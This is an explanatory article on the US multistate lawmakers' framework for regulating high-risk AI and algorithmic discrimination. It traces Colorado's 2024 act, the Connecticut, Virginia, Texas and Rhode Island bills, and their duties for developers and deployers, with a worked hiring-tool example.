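# The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group's framework for high-risk AI and algorithmic discrimination

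## 2022 to May 2024: where the framework came from

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group is a bipartisan group of more than 200 US state lawmakers who coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) legislation. Senator James Maroney, a Connecticut Democrat, chairs it. Its members began working together in 2022, when Congress had passed no general law on AI, and several later wrote bills based on a shared framework. Under that framework, an AI system is "high-risk" if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision materially affects a person's access to, or terms for, such things as a job, a loan, housing or health care. The company that builds the system (the developer) and the company that uses it (the deployer) must each guard against algorithmic discrimination. This means unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from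 the system's use and fall on people because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Colorado was the first state to enact the framework, in May 2024, but repealed it two years later before it took effect.

### The Working Group

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank that draws over 90% of its funding from the private sector, convened the group and administered it until February 2025. The lawmakers set the agenda. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for legislators and their staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page, all sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could not tell outsiders who had taken which view. Anyone tracing a clause's origin therefore has to compare the published drafts.

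Besides Maroney, the steering committee had six Democratic legislators: Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. It also had three Republicans: Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Fiona McFarland of Florida and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. Maureen Mahoney, an official at California's privacy agency, was a member too. By November 2024, only Indiana, Alabama and North Dakota had never taken part in the working group. The group was probably much smaller when its members wrote the first bills. *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*, a notice about the 2024 act from a trade group called the Coalition for Healthcare Communication, puts the group's size at about 30 lawmakers.

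In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They wrote that they had been working together since 2022 because they thought Congress would probably not act. They listed their shared beliefs: that AI policy should rest on strong privacy law, that people have a right to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and that humans must be able to oversee important systems. The list does not include a duty to prevent discrimination, which is the centre of the framework. The signatories also announced draft model bills for January and said that a model bill from some members did not imply endorsement by any other member or the steering committee.

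The disclaimer suited a group whose members did not agree on a text. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024) reported that Maroney was planning a public forum on two proposals, a model bill from the group's side and a separate one by Capriglione that might appeal to Republican states. A joint endorsement would have forced the committee to choose between them. But Maroney wanted more than conversation, and in Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024), he described the goal as a basic legislative framework that one state after another could copy, making compliance easier for companies working in many states.

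### Discrimination without intent

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the vendor has removed race and sex from the data. The software gives points for an unbroken work history because the employer's successful past hires had one. Among the applicants, more women than men have taken time out to raise children. The software passes 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, even though nobody at either company meant to turn women away.

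US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as when an employer marks down every application from a woman. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one protected group more than others. The ranking software has a disparate impact on women even though it involves no disparate treatment.

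Rice, Francis and Lamont point out in *U.S. State AI Legislation* (2024) that a disparate impact is not unlawful in itself, so a court has to ask whether it is justified. One version of the test appears in the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The employer must first show that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same interest with a less unequal effect. In the example, the employer would need evidence that gaps in a work history predict poor work, and a rejected applicant might answer that a skills test predicts it just as well and passes more women.

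Few people dispute that these rules already apply to software, but violations are hard to detect. The applicant sees only a rejection. The employer may know nothing about how the vendor trained the system, and the vendor, as Rice and colleagues note, often has no access to the environment where its customers run it. The framework gives developers and deployers separate duties because each has information the other lacks.

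### From Connecticut to Colorado

Maroney wrote Connecticut's 2022 data privacy law and then turned to AI. In 2023 the state set up its own AI working group, separate from the multistate one, to recommend rules based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and similar documents. Maroney's Senate Bill 2 included many of the group's recommendations, according to *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), a report by CBIA, the state's main business association.

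The February 2024 draft of SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already had most of the later structure, including separate duties of reasonable care for developers and deployers, with documents and assessments to support them. The test for how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies kept changing. The February draft required the system to be a "controlling factor", a term that California legislators had used in a 2023 bill without defining it. Civil rights groups disliked the term because a company could escape the law by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software proposed. Industry objected to the loosest alternative, which covered any system that "facilitates" a decision, because it might apply to a spreadsheet.

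"Substantial factor" was the compromise. The version that the Connecticut Senate passed defines it as a factor that assists in making a consequential decision and is capable of altering the outcome (summarised in Rice, 2024, *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*). If a recruiter reads the software's ranking and then decides alone whom to interview, the employer can argue that the recruiter was the controlling factor, but would find it much harder to argue that a different ranking could not have changed the result. Industry found the compromise unclear, and civil society groups found it weak.

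Rice and colleagues credit SB 2 with introducing the phrase "substantial factor", but the drafts leave some doubt. Connecticut's substitute bill, which LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00002 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces, still has "controlling factor". The first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), Rodriguez's bill, already has "substantial factor", defined differently as a "key factor" in a human's decision-making. Colorado's final act has nearly the same definition as the Connecticut Senate's text. Maroney and Rodriguez worked closely together, and I think wording probably passed in both directions between the two bills that spring.

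The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 on 24 April 2024 by 24 votes to 12, with every Republican opposed. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, and Google had moved from opposition to neutrality, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). The Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, opposed the bill because he feared it would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier among the states. Business groups also worried about Connecticut becoming an outlier. In *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), CBIA complained that no other state in the Northeast had proposed anything similar, and said employers wanted the rules to take effect only once enough neighbouring states had adopted them. Lamont told reporters that he would veto the bill, and the House let the session end on 8 May without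 a vote, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024).

Colorado's bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on 17 May. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried about the effect on the state's technology industry and about a "patchwork" of state rules that would hold back competition. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, and Polis was counting on fixes before then.

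Polis also objected that the act regulated results "regardless of intent", as Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) reported. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because disparate impact law already covers unintended results and the act's definition covers only treatment or impact that is "unlawful". The act's new requirement was a duty to look for such results in advance.

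Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, gave a less flattering account of the text's origins. He told The Colorado Sun that the Colorado bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". Workday, an HR software company, responded that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Its reply does not rule out Scherer's claim, since Rodriguez acknowledged Connecticut's influence on the Colorado bill, but it does not establish who drafted what either.

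### What came from the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act the same year, with a basic design similar to that of Colorado's law. Both laws attach the heaviest duties to particular uses of AI and leave most software alone. Both divide those duties between the company that makes a system (the "provider" in Europe, the "developer" in Colorado) and the deployer that uses it. Hiring, education and credit appear on both lists of sensitive uses.

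The closest match in wording is in the exclusions. A system on the EU's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and Article 6(3) lists four ways to qualify for this exclusion. The first covers systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task"; the law firm Freshfields gives the example of sorting documents into categories. The second covers improving work that a human has already finished. The third covers detecting decision-making patterns, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment. Such a tool might check afterwards whether a teacher's marks had departed from that teacher's usual pattern. The last covers preparatory tasks.

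Rodriguez's bill, as introduced, had all four exclusions in almost the same words. The signed act, in the Colorado General Assembly's text, has only those for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns. Losing the exclusion for preparatory tasks mattered because a company could say that nearly any ranking tool only prepares for a human's decision. Some European companies seem to have reasoned this way. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the compliance vendor Secure Privacy warns that regulators may disagree with companies that have already exempted a ranking or filtering tool because a person makes the final decision. The legislature also removed duties for makers of general-purpose models, including a copyright policy and a summary of training content, both of which have close counterparts in the EU act.

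The Colorado bill left out much of the European law. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that it meets the legal requirements, and for some products an outside body must do the assessing. A Colorado developer had to give its customers documentation but needed no approval to sell. The EU also bans certain practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring, while Colorado's act had no list of banned practices.

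The EU and Colorado also differ in the interests they protect. In the EU, a system can be high-risk because of the danger it poses to "health, safety, or fundamental rights", according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026). Colorado's duty of care covered only discrimination, so a hospital system that misdiagnosed patients of every group equally often would not have breached it.

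Europe's high-risk duties are not yet in force either. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety law covers. Critics of the Working Group nonetheless made its borrowing from Europe one of their main objections in 2025.

### A voluntary guide as a legal yardstick

For the question of what a careful company actually does, the drafters turned to an American source. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies are free to ignore it. It sorts the work into four functions:

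- Govern: set policies and decide who answers for them.
- Map: work out what a system is for and whom it may affect.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

SB 2 used this guide as a standard as early as the February draft, and Colorado's act did the same. The act required deployers to have a risk management program, meaning standing policies, processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination risks. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of NIST's guidance, the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. A company could replace NIST's guidance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

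The guide was still formally optional, but if the act had taken effect, ignoring the guide would have carried a legal risk. The attorney general could have cited a missing step as evidence that a company's program was unreasonable. A company that had followed the guide could have pointed to that in response, and would have met part of the requirements for one of the act's defenses. Because the act referred to the latest version, NIST could have changed the standard in Colorado by revising the guide, without a vote by the state legislature. NIST also wrote the guide to inform judgment and set no passing threshold, so someone would still have had to decide how much of it was enough for a firm of 60 people with one screening tool.

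### Debts to privacy and civil rights law

Colorado's act was to define a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect". Rice and colleagues trace such language to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law that restricts certain fully automated decisions. Privacy laws in Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut had already borrowed it to define which profiling consumers may opt out of, so it was available to Maroney in Connecticut's own statute. In those state laws the phrase triggers only that opt-out right, but in the framework it helps determine whether a company has any of the high-risk duties. Whether an effect is "significant" often depends on the facts of the case, and that uncertainty carries over to the framework.

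The framework also draws on the Lawyers' Committee's model bill. That bill's ban on discrimination does not apply to algorithms used solely for self-testing to find or prevent bias, or solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The bill also exempts private clubs, as federal civil rights law does. Without the self-testing exemption, a company might fear that running a suspect system on test data to measure its bias would itself break the law. SB 2 lacked these exemptions in February 2024, but the substitute bill included them, and Colorado's act contains them almost verbatim.

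These were exceptions to a rule that the states did not adopt. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposed prohibiting developers and deployers from offering or using an algorithm in any way that causes a disparate impact, and allowing individuals to sue. Connecticut's Senate and Colorado's legislature replaced the prohibition with a duty to take reasonable care and left enforcement to the attorney general. Industry representatives supported that choice. Consumer advocates saw it as a departure from civil rights standards, because a company that had been careful enough could escape liability under the act even if its system discriminated.

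## May 2024 to January 2025: what the framework required

The signed text of Colorado's SB 24-205 is the best guide to how the framework worked, because later bills took much of their wording from it. The act's duties never took effect.

### Which systems the act covered

A company had to answer four questions to find out whether it had any obligations, starting with whether its software was an AI system. The Colorado General Assembly adapted its definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Colorado left out the OECD's remark that systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment, and so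 risked covering simpler software. But the omission may not have changed much, because the remark is only that systems differ in these respects.

To count as consequential, a decision had to concern one of eight areas: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It also had to have a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received the opportunity or service, or on its cost or terms. A bank could therefore be making a consequential decision when it approved a loan at a higher interest rate, as well as when it refused one. It was less clear whether advertising counted. Rice and colleagues found no consensus among lawmakers on whether to regulate software that determines who sees an advertisement, and Colorado's act does not mention it.

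Lawmakers argued most about the third question, whether the system's output was a substantial factor in the decision. The act's general test was whether the output could have altered the outcome. Any AI-generated prediction, recommendation or other content about a person also counted if someone used it as a basis for the decision. A credit score that a loan officer weighed against other evidence would have counted even if the officer often disagreed with it.

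The looser alternative, "facilitating" a decision, appeared in early draft rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which later narrowed it to "substantially facilitate". Industry worried that "facilitating" would cover not only spreadsheets but also scheduling software, which helps an employer hire by booking interviews but doesn't affect who gets the job. Civil rights groups opposed the stricter alternative, "controlling factor", because people might rubber-stamp a system's output.

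New York City's experience gives some support to the civil rights groups. Its law on hiring software covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, so the figures do not show how many evaded the law, but they suggest that outsiders learn little when each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

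Finally, the act excluded certain technologies. Besides the two exclusions with European origins, for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns, it listed 18 kinds of ordinary technology, including firewalls, spellcheckers, spreadsheets, video games and chatbots with a suitable use policy. Other states have used this list as a template, according to *AI Policy Defined*, an explainer from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. However, the list had almost no legal effect, because the act excluded each technology "unless" it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was outside the act anyway.

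Some industries had exemptions because other regulators already supervised them. Insurers subject to Colorado's earlier law on predictive models counted as compliant. So did banks whose examiners applied AI rules that were at least as strict as the act's and required regular audits for discrimination. The act also did not apply to systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration. Anyone relying on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

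### What the developer owed

Most of the developer's duties consisted of telling deployers what it knew about its system. The developer had to give each deployer a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and of any uses it knew to be harmful or inappropriate. It also had to supply documents on:

- the kinds of data it had used for training, and how it had checked them for bias
- how it had tested the system before selling it
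- the system's known limits, including any risk of discrimination, and what the developer had done about that risk
- how people should use the system and monitor it, and how they should not use it.

The deployer needed enough information to write its own impact assessment. The act suggested documents that AI companies already produced, such as model cards, which briefly describe a model's purpose, performance and limits.

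The developer's website or a public inventory had to describe the types of high-risk system the developer offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination. The developer had to warn the attorney general and every deployer it knew of within 90 days after its own testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or after a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. The developer could withhold trade secrets. The attorney general could demand the documents the developer gave to deployers, but the public could not obtain them through an open-records request.

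A customer could also become a developer, because the definition included anyone who deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. An employer that retrained a vendor's ranking tool on its own past hires might have qualified, but it would have had to write the developer's documents only if it supplied the tool to an unaffiliated company.

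### What the deployer owed

The deployer's duties began with the risk management program, judged against NIST's guidance, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, or one for a group of comparable systems. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. As far as the deployer could reasonably know these things, the assessment had to cover:

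- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the categories of data going in, and the outputs
- the categories of data the deployer had used to customise the system, if any
- any metrics used to judge performance, and the system's known limits
- what the deployer did to be open about the system, for example by telling people when it was in use
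- monitoring and safeguards after deployment.

Rice and colleagues explain that an audit tests a system against particular metrics, such as accuracy, while an impact assessment records the system's purpose, risks and safeguards so that a company can judge what to do. Colorado required no audit and prescribed no metric, which left room for superficial assessments. There was reason to be cautious about requiring audits, since auditors have no agreed methods yet, and critics of New York City's audit rule think its required statistics may be unreliable. But Colorado's deployers also had to review each system every year to make sure it was not causing discrimination, which seems hard for an employer to do without comparing results between groups.

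Deployers also had duties to the people affected by their decisions. Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, what the system was for and what kind of decision was being made. It had to describe the system in plain language, give contact details and explain any right to opt out under Colorado's privacy law. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, including how and how much the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data it had processed. The person could then correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life.

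The deployer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and keep its assessments of each system for at least three years after last using it. If it discovered that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Companies offering any AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not it was high-risk, had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious.

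### Reasonable care and enforcement

Besides these specific duties, developers and deployers had a general duty of reasonable care, which applied to any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. A developer's duty covered only risks from the uses it intended or had contracted for.

Because "reasonable" is vague, the act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out its listed duties and any others the attorney general added by rule. The attorney general could still try to rebut this presumption. The act does not say what evidence would have been enough, but one obvious example is an impact assessment in which the company recorded a serious risk that it then did nothing about. A company that skipped a listed duty lost the presumption and also violated the act. Any violation was an unfair trade practice, so a deployer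 with no impact assessment would have broken the law even if its system treated everyone fairly.

The affirmative defense was for companies that had already broken a rule. To use it, a company had to have found and fixed the violation through feedback it encouraged, an internal review or adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It also had to comply otherwise with a recognised risk management framework. A company relying on the two named standards had to follow both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a stricter requirement than the one for the risk management program. The company had to prove that it met these conditions.

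Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk management program, the impact assessment, the yearly review and the public summary. To qualify, they had to avoid training the system on their own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and show consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to use reasonable care, provide notices and reasons, and allow corrections and appeals. According to Rice and colleagues, some lawmakers opposed such exemptions because civil rights law makes none for small businesses, although the main federal law on job discrimination in fact applies only to employers with at least 15 employees.

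Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected job applicant could not sue under it. The applicant could still sue under existing discrimination law, where neither the presumption nor the affirmative defense would have helped the employer.

California's AB 2930, which failed in 2024, would have prohibited certain uses of decision tools instead of requiring companies to take care. The August 2024 version barred deployers from using a tool, and developers from supplying it, if an impact assessment identified "a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Earlier versions prohibited deployers from using tools in a way that resulted in discrimination. Rice and colleagues note that a prohibition is more likely than a requirement to take care to create strict liability, which makes a company liable however careful it has been.

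Each approach creates an awkward incentive. When an adverse finding takes a product off the market, the company writing the assessment has a reason not to search thoroughly for problems. Colorado's rule made it safer to search, but a company could hope that complete documentation would protect it when its system did harm.

### A hiring tool that advances fewer women

Suppose the act had taken effect on its original date, 1 February 2026, and an employer with 200 staff started using a vendor's screening tool on 1 March. In the first round, 500 men and 500 women apply. The tool advances 150 of the men (30%) and 105 of the women (21%), so the women's rate is 70% of the men's (0.21 ÷ 0.30).

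The usual test for such a figure is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the employee selection guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Four fifths of 30% is 24%, or 120 women, and the tool's total is 15 below that.

Colorado's act does not contain this rule or any other numerical threshold. The ratio does not determine whether the tool is unlawful, because the employer may be able to justify what the tool measures, and a practice with a ratio above 0.80 can still be unlawful. The ratio also does not account for sample size. If the tool had advanced 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would have been 0.67, but the gap could easily have been due to chance. With 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of nine percentage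 points or more only about one time in a thousand.

The vendor and the employer would have had these duties:

| When | Vendor (developer) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| When the employer starts using the tool | Supplies the documents; describes its high-risk systems publicly | Runs a risk management program; completes an impact assessment; describes its high-risk systems on its website |
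| Before the tool screens anyone | No separate duty | Notifies all 1,000 applicants |
| After the screening | No separate duty | Gives the 745 rejected applicants reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal |
| Within 90 days of learning of discrimination | Warns the attorney general and known deployers | Notifies the attorney general |
| Within 90 days of a substantial modification | Updates its public statement | Completes a new impact assessment |
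| Every year | No fixed yearly duty | Repeats the impact assessment; checks that the tool is not discriminating |

The act set no exact deadline for the first impact assessment, though a cautious employer would have finished it before switching the tool on.

The employer's 90 days began when it discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, which by definition had to be unlawful. Calculating the ratio of 0.70 would not by itself have started that period, so an employer that sincerely believed it could justify the tool had nothing to report. The vendor had to report at a lower level of certainty, but the act did not require the employer to send the vendor the results.

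The duty of reasonable care would have mattered sooner, because once the employer knew the figures, it could hardly have kept using the tool without asking which inputs produced the gap, whether they predicted job performance, and whether another test would work as well. Under the August 2024 version of AB 2930, the employer would have had to stop using the tool if its impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination.

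### The January 2025 model draft

In January 2025 the Working Group invited comments on a draft for other states to use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025) describes it as a "High-Risk AI" framework based on legislation by Maroney and Rodriguez. Copies of the draft are hard to find, so the evidence for its contents is indirect, from testimony and related bills. The draft was not the same text as Connecticut's new bill, since the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) lists the two separately.

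The fullest account comes from a critic, Abbate (2025), who commented on the draft and its Connecticut variation for a software trade association in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*. Abbate asked for narrower definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "substantial factor" and "consequential decision", so the draft evidently kept Colorado's main concepts. It seems to have gone further on education. Colorado's act refers only to enrolment and opportunities, while Abbate objected to a long, open-ended list of situations. Rhode Island's bill S 627, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), may have a similar list. It covers assessments, plagiarism detection, accreditation, certification, admissions and financial aid.

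Rhode Island's bill also has a third role, the "integrator", a company that builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without substantially modifying it. MultiState's example is an HR software company that puts another firm's résumé-scoring model into its applicant-tracking system. Under Colorado's definitions, that company might have been neither a developer nor a deployer. Rhode Island's bill would have required integrators to use reasonable care, publish a statement about their systems and agree by contract with the developer on who would supply the documents.

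It is uncertain whether the integrator came from the model draft. Abbate complained that "some proposals" used the term but did not say which. Connecticut's 2025 bill used it, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025). The Connecticut General Assembly's definition of algorithmic discrimination also matches Rhode Island's almost word for word. Rhode Island revived the documentation duties for general-purpose models that Colorado had dropped, and Abbate described technical documentation as a Connecticut addition. Much of S 627 therefore probably came from Connecticut's bill rather than directly from the model draft.

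Several of Rhode Island's changes would have helped companies. An AI output had to alter the outcome to be a substantial factor, while in Colorado it only had to be capable of doing so. An output did not count if a person had meaningfully considered the data behind it and had authority to change the result. The bill also replaced the exemption for small deployers with a provision that let a deployer of any size, on certain conditions, transfer its risk management and assessment duties to the developer by contract. This idea may have come from Connecticut, where Maroney had told Pluribus News that the state's bill would relieve deployers of off-the-shelf systems of some requirements.

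Applicants would have gained a right to examine the data used against them, but they could have appealed only if the decision was based on inaccurate data. A woman the hiring tool marked down for a real career break could have appealed in Colorado but not in Rhode Island. Rhode Island's bill also required a report to the attorney general only if a system had discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers. Only 500 women applied in the example, so the employer would not have had to file a report for that round, even if a court had found the tool unlawful.

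## 2025: the bills in other states and the objections to them

### A public hearing on two drafts

On 27 January 2025 the Working Group set aside four hours for comments on the framework based on Maroney's and Rodriguez's bills and on Capriglione's Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. The group's sessions were usually confidential, but anyone could watch this one on YouTube. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's programme, the chair selected the 15 speakers, several of them by lottery from members of the public who had asked to take part. Each speaker had five minutes, followed by up to ten minutes of questions from lawmakers.

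The Consumer Federation of America, which testified, complained that "the vast majority" of the invited speakers represented industry. The programme shows a smaller majority, with eight of the 15 speakers coming from companies or their trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Workday. Five came from consumer and civil liberties groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. The other two came from Duke University and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit.

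Abbate, speaking for the software trade association, called the framework thoughtful but wanted it narrower. Abbate asked lawmakers to tighten the definitions, count only "measurable, demonstrable harm" as discrimination, and make deployers alone responsible for informing consumers, since developers often can't see how their customers use a system. BSA (2024), another software group that testified, had proposed edits to Colorado's act a month earlier. Those edits seem to have made a system high-risk only if its intended purpose was to make a consequential decision. That definition would probably have excluded a general chatbot, even when an employer used it to rank applicants.

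Consumer groups wanted stricter bills. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, urged lawmakers to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, write broad definitions without loopholes and let individuals sue. In *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America objected to overbroad exemptions and affirmative defenses, and also called for a right to sue and more resources for enforcement. An attorney general with a small staff can bring only a few cases. But private lawsuits would have made every vague definition more expensive for companies, because any rejected applicant could have asked a court to interpret it.

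### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

By mid-January, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) had counted 11 bills of this type in seven states: Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Mexico, New York, Texas and Virginia. Most left enforcement to the attorney general, but Hawaii's would have let individuals sue for up to $10,000 per violation. MultiState expected members of the Working Group to introduce such bills in "at least a dozen or two states" that year.

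Virginia came closest to enacting a law like Colorado's. In February, its legislature passed HB 2094, a bill by Michelle Maldonado of the group's steering committee. The bill would have taken effect on 1 July 2026 and been enforced by the attorney general, according to Steptoe's *Virginia High-Risk AI Bill Vetoed* (2025). Observers thought it friendlier to business than Colorado's act, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025). One reason may be the exclusion for preparatory tasks, which Colorado had deleted but which still appears in the Virginia text quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, a February 2025 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called the bill "full of loopholes".

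Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March despite these concessions. In *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), he wrote that laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and libel, and that a "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry. He thought the burden would be especially heavy for small firms and startups without large legal departments. He also predicted harm to jobs and investment, but gave no estimate of either.

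In Texas the legislature passed a bill after its sponsor, Capriglione, had removed most of the framework. He had promoted his original proposal as a "red state model". His first draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, covered "regulation and reporting" by businesses as well as state agencies. The introduced version, HB 1709, placed duties on developers, deployers and a third category, distributors, and created an AI council that could make rules. Even Abbate, who wanted lighter regulation, warned that the bill's exemption for systems under "human oversight" might open loopholes.

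Governor Greg Abbott signed a different bill, HB 149, on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025) says that most of the bill's burdens fall on government bodies and very few on private companies. Its main discrimination rule bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination. The section on constitutional rights is even narrower, applying only to someone who acts with the "sole intent" of infringing those rights (Texas Legislature, 2025).

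According to Fisher Phillips' summary, disparate impact *alone* is not enough to establish discrimination under the act. This is more exact than Ackie and colleagues' statement that the act eliminates disparate impact as a theory of discrimination, since a lawyer could presumably still use unequal results as one piece of evidence of a company's intent. If a hiring tool advanced fewer women than men, and nobody had meant it to, the employer would not have violated the Texas ban. It could still face a claim under federal employment law, which the state cannot repeal.

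Texas kept some of the framework, mostly the parts that protect companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and an affirmative defense for companies that fix a violation and follow a recognised risk management framework. Texas offered this protection with far fewer duties than Colorado's act, which gave companies a similar presumption for completing impact assessments and the other listed duties.

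Connecticut's second SB 2 met resistance from Governor Ned Lamont, who had stopped the first. In January, he said he preferred a narrow law on deepfakes, and he worried that broad regulation might make a young programmer feel safer working in Georgia. The bill began as a broad high-risk framework, but the version that passed the Senate was mainly about transparency, and it did not become law. The state did make a modest change that year through SB 1295, which amended the privacy law from which Maroney had started to cover automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

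No state enacted a new high-risk framework in 2025. Gluck and colleagues classed about 11% of the 210 AI bills they tracked as high-risk or automated-decision bills. Only five of these advanced beyond one chamber, and 19 never got past introduction. Utah and Montana, both Republican-led, did use ideas such as "high-risk" systems or consequential decisions, but in narrower laws.

### The plumber and the dentist

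Besides the bills' cost, Ball objected to impact assessments, which he argued were "fundamentally outdated" for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT (*The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States*, 2025). A chatbot has thousands of uses, while a bank's loan-scoring model has one or a few. Ball thought businesses would put off adopting AI if the law required an assessment for each use. He suggested that even a plumber or an electrician might have to write one before using a chatbot to draft invoices, because an invoice affects the customer's terms of service.

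Ball made the argument more carefully in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, which begins with the case for assessments. A bank that trains a model on its old loans may reproduce past discrimination. Until 1974, he notes, a bank could refuse a woman a loan unless a man co-signed. Building such a model already takes time and money, so it seems reasonable to make the bank check its data first.

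Ball then imagined a dentist who asks a new model to help with paperwork. Within a minute, the model completes the forms, writes software to automate the office and builds a statistical model that predicts patients' dental needs and suggests new prices. Ball called this a Catch-22, because the dentist would have to describe the system's purpose and intended uses in an assessment but couldn't know what the system was good for without trying it.

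The plumber is a poor example, at least for Colorado, because the act covered decisions in eight areas that did not include plumbing or electrical repairs. The list varied between states, and some bills added utilities, but that category would not obviously have included plumbers.

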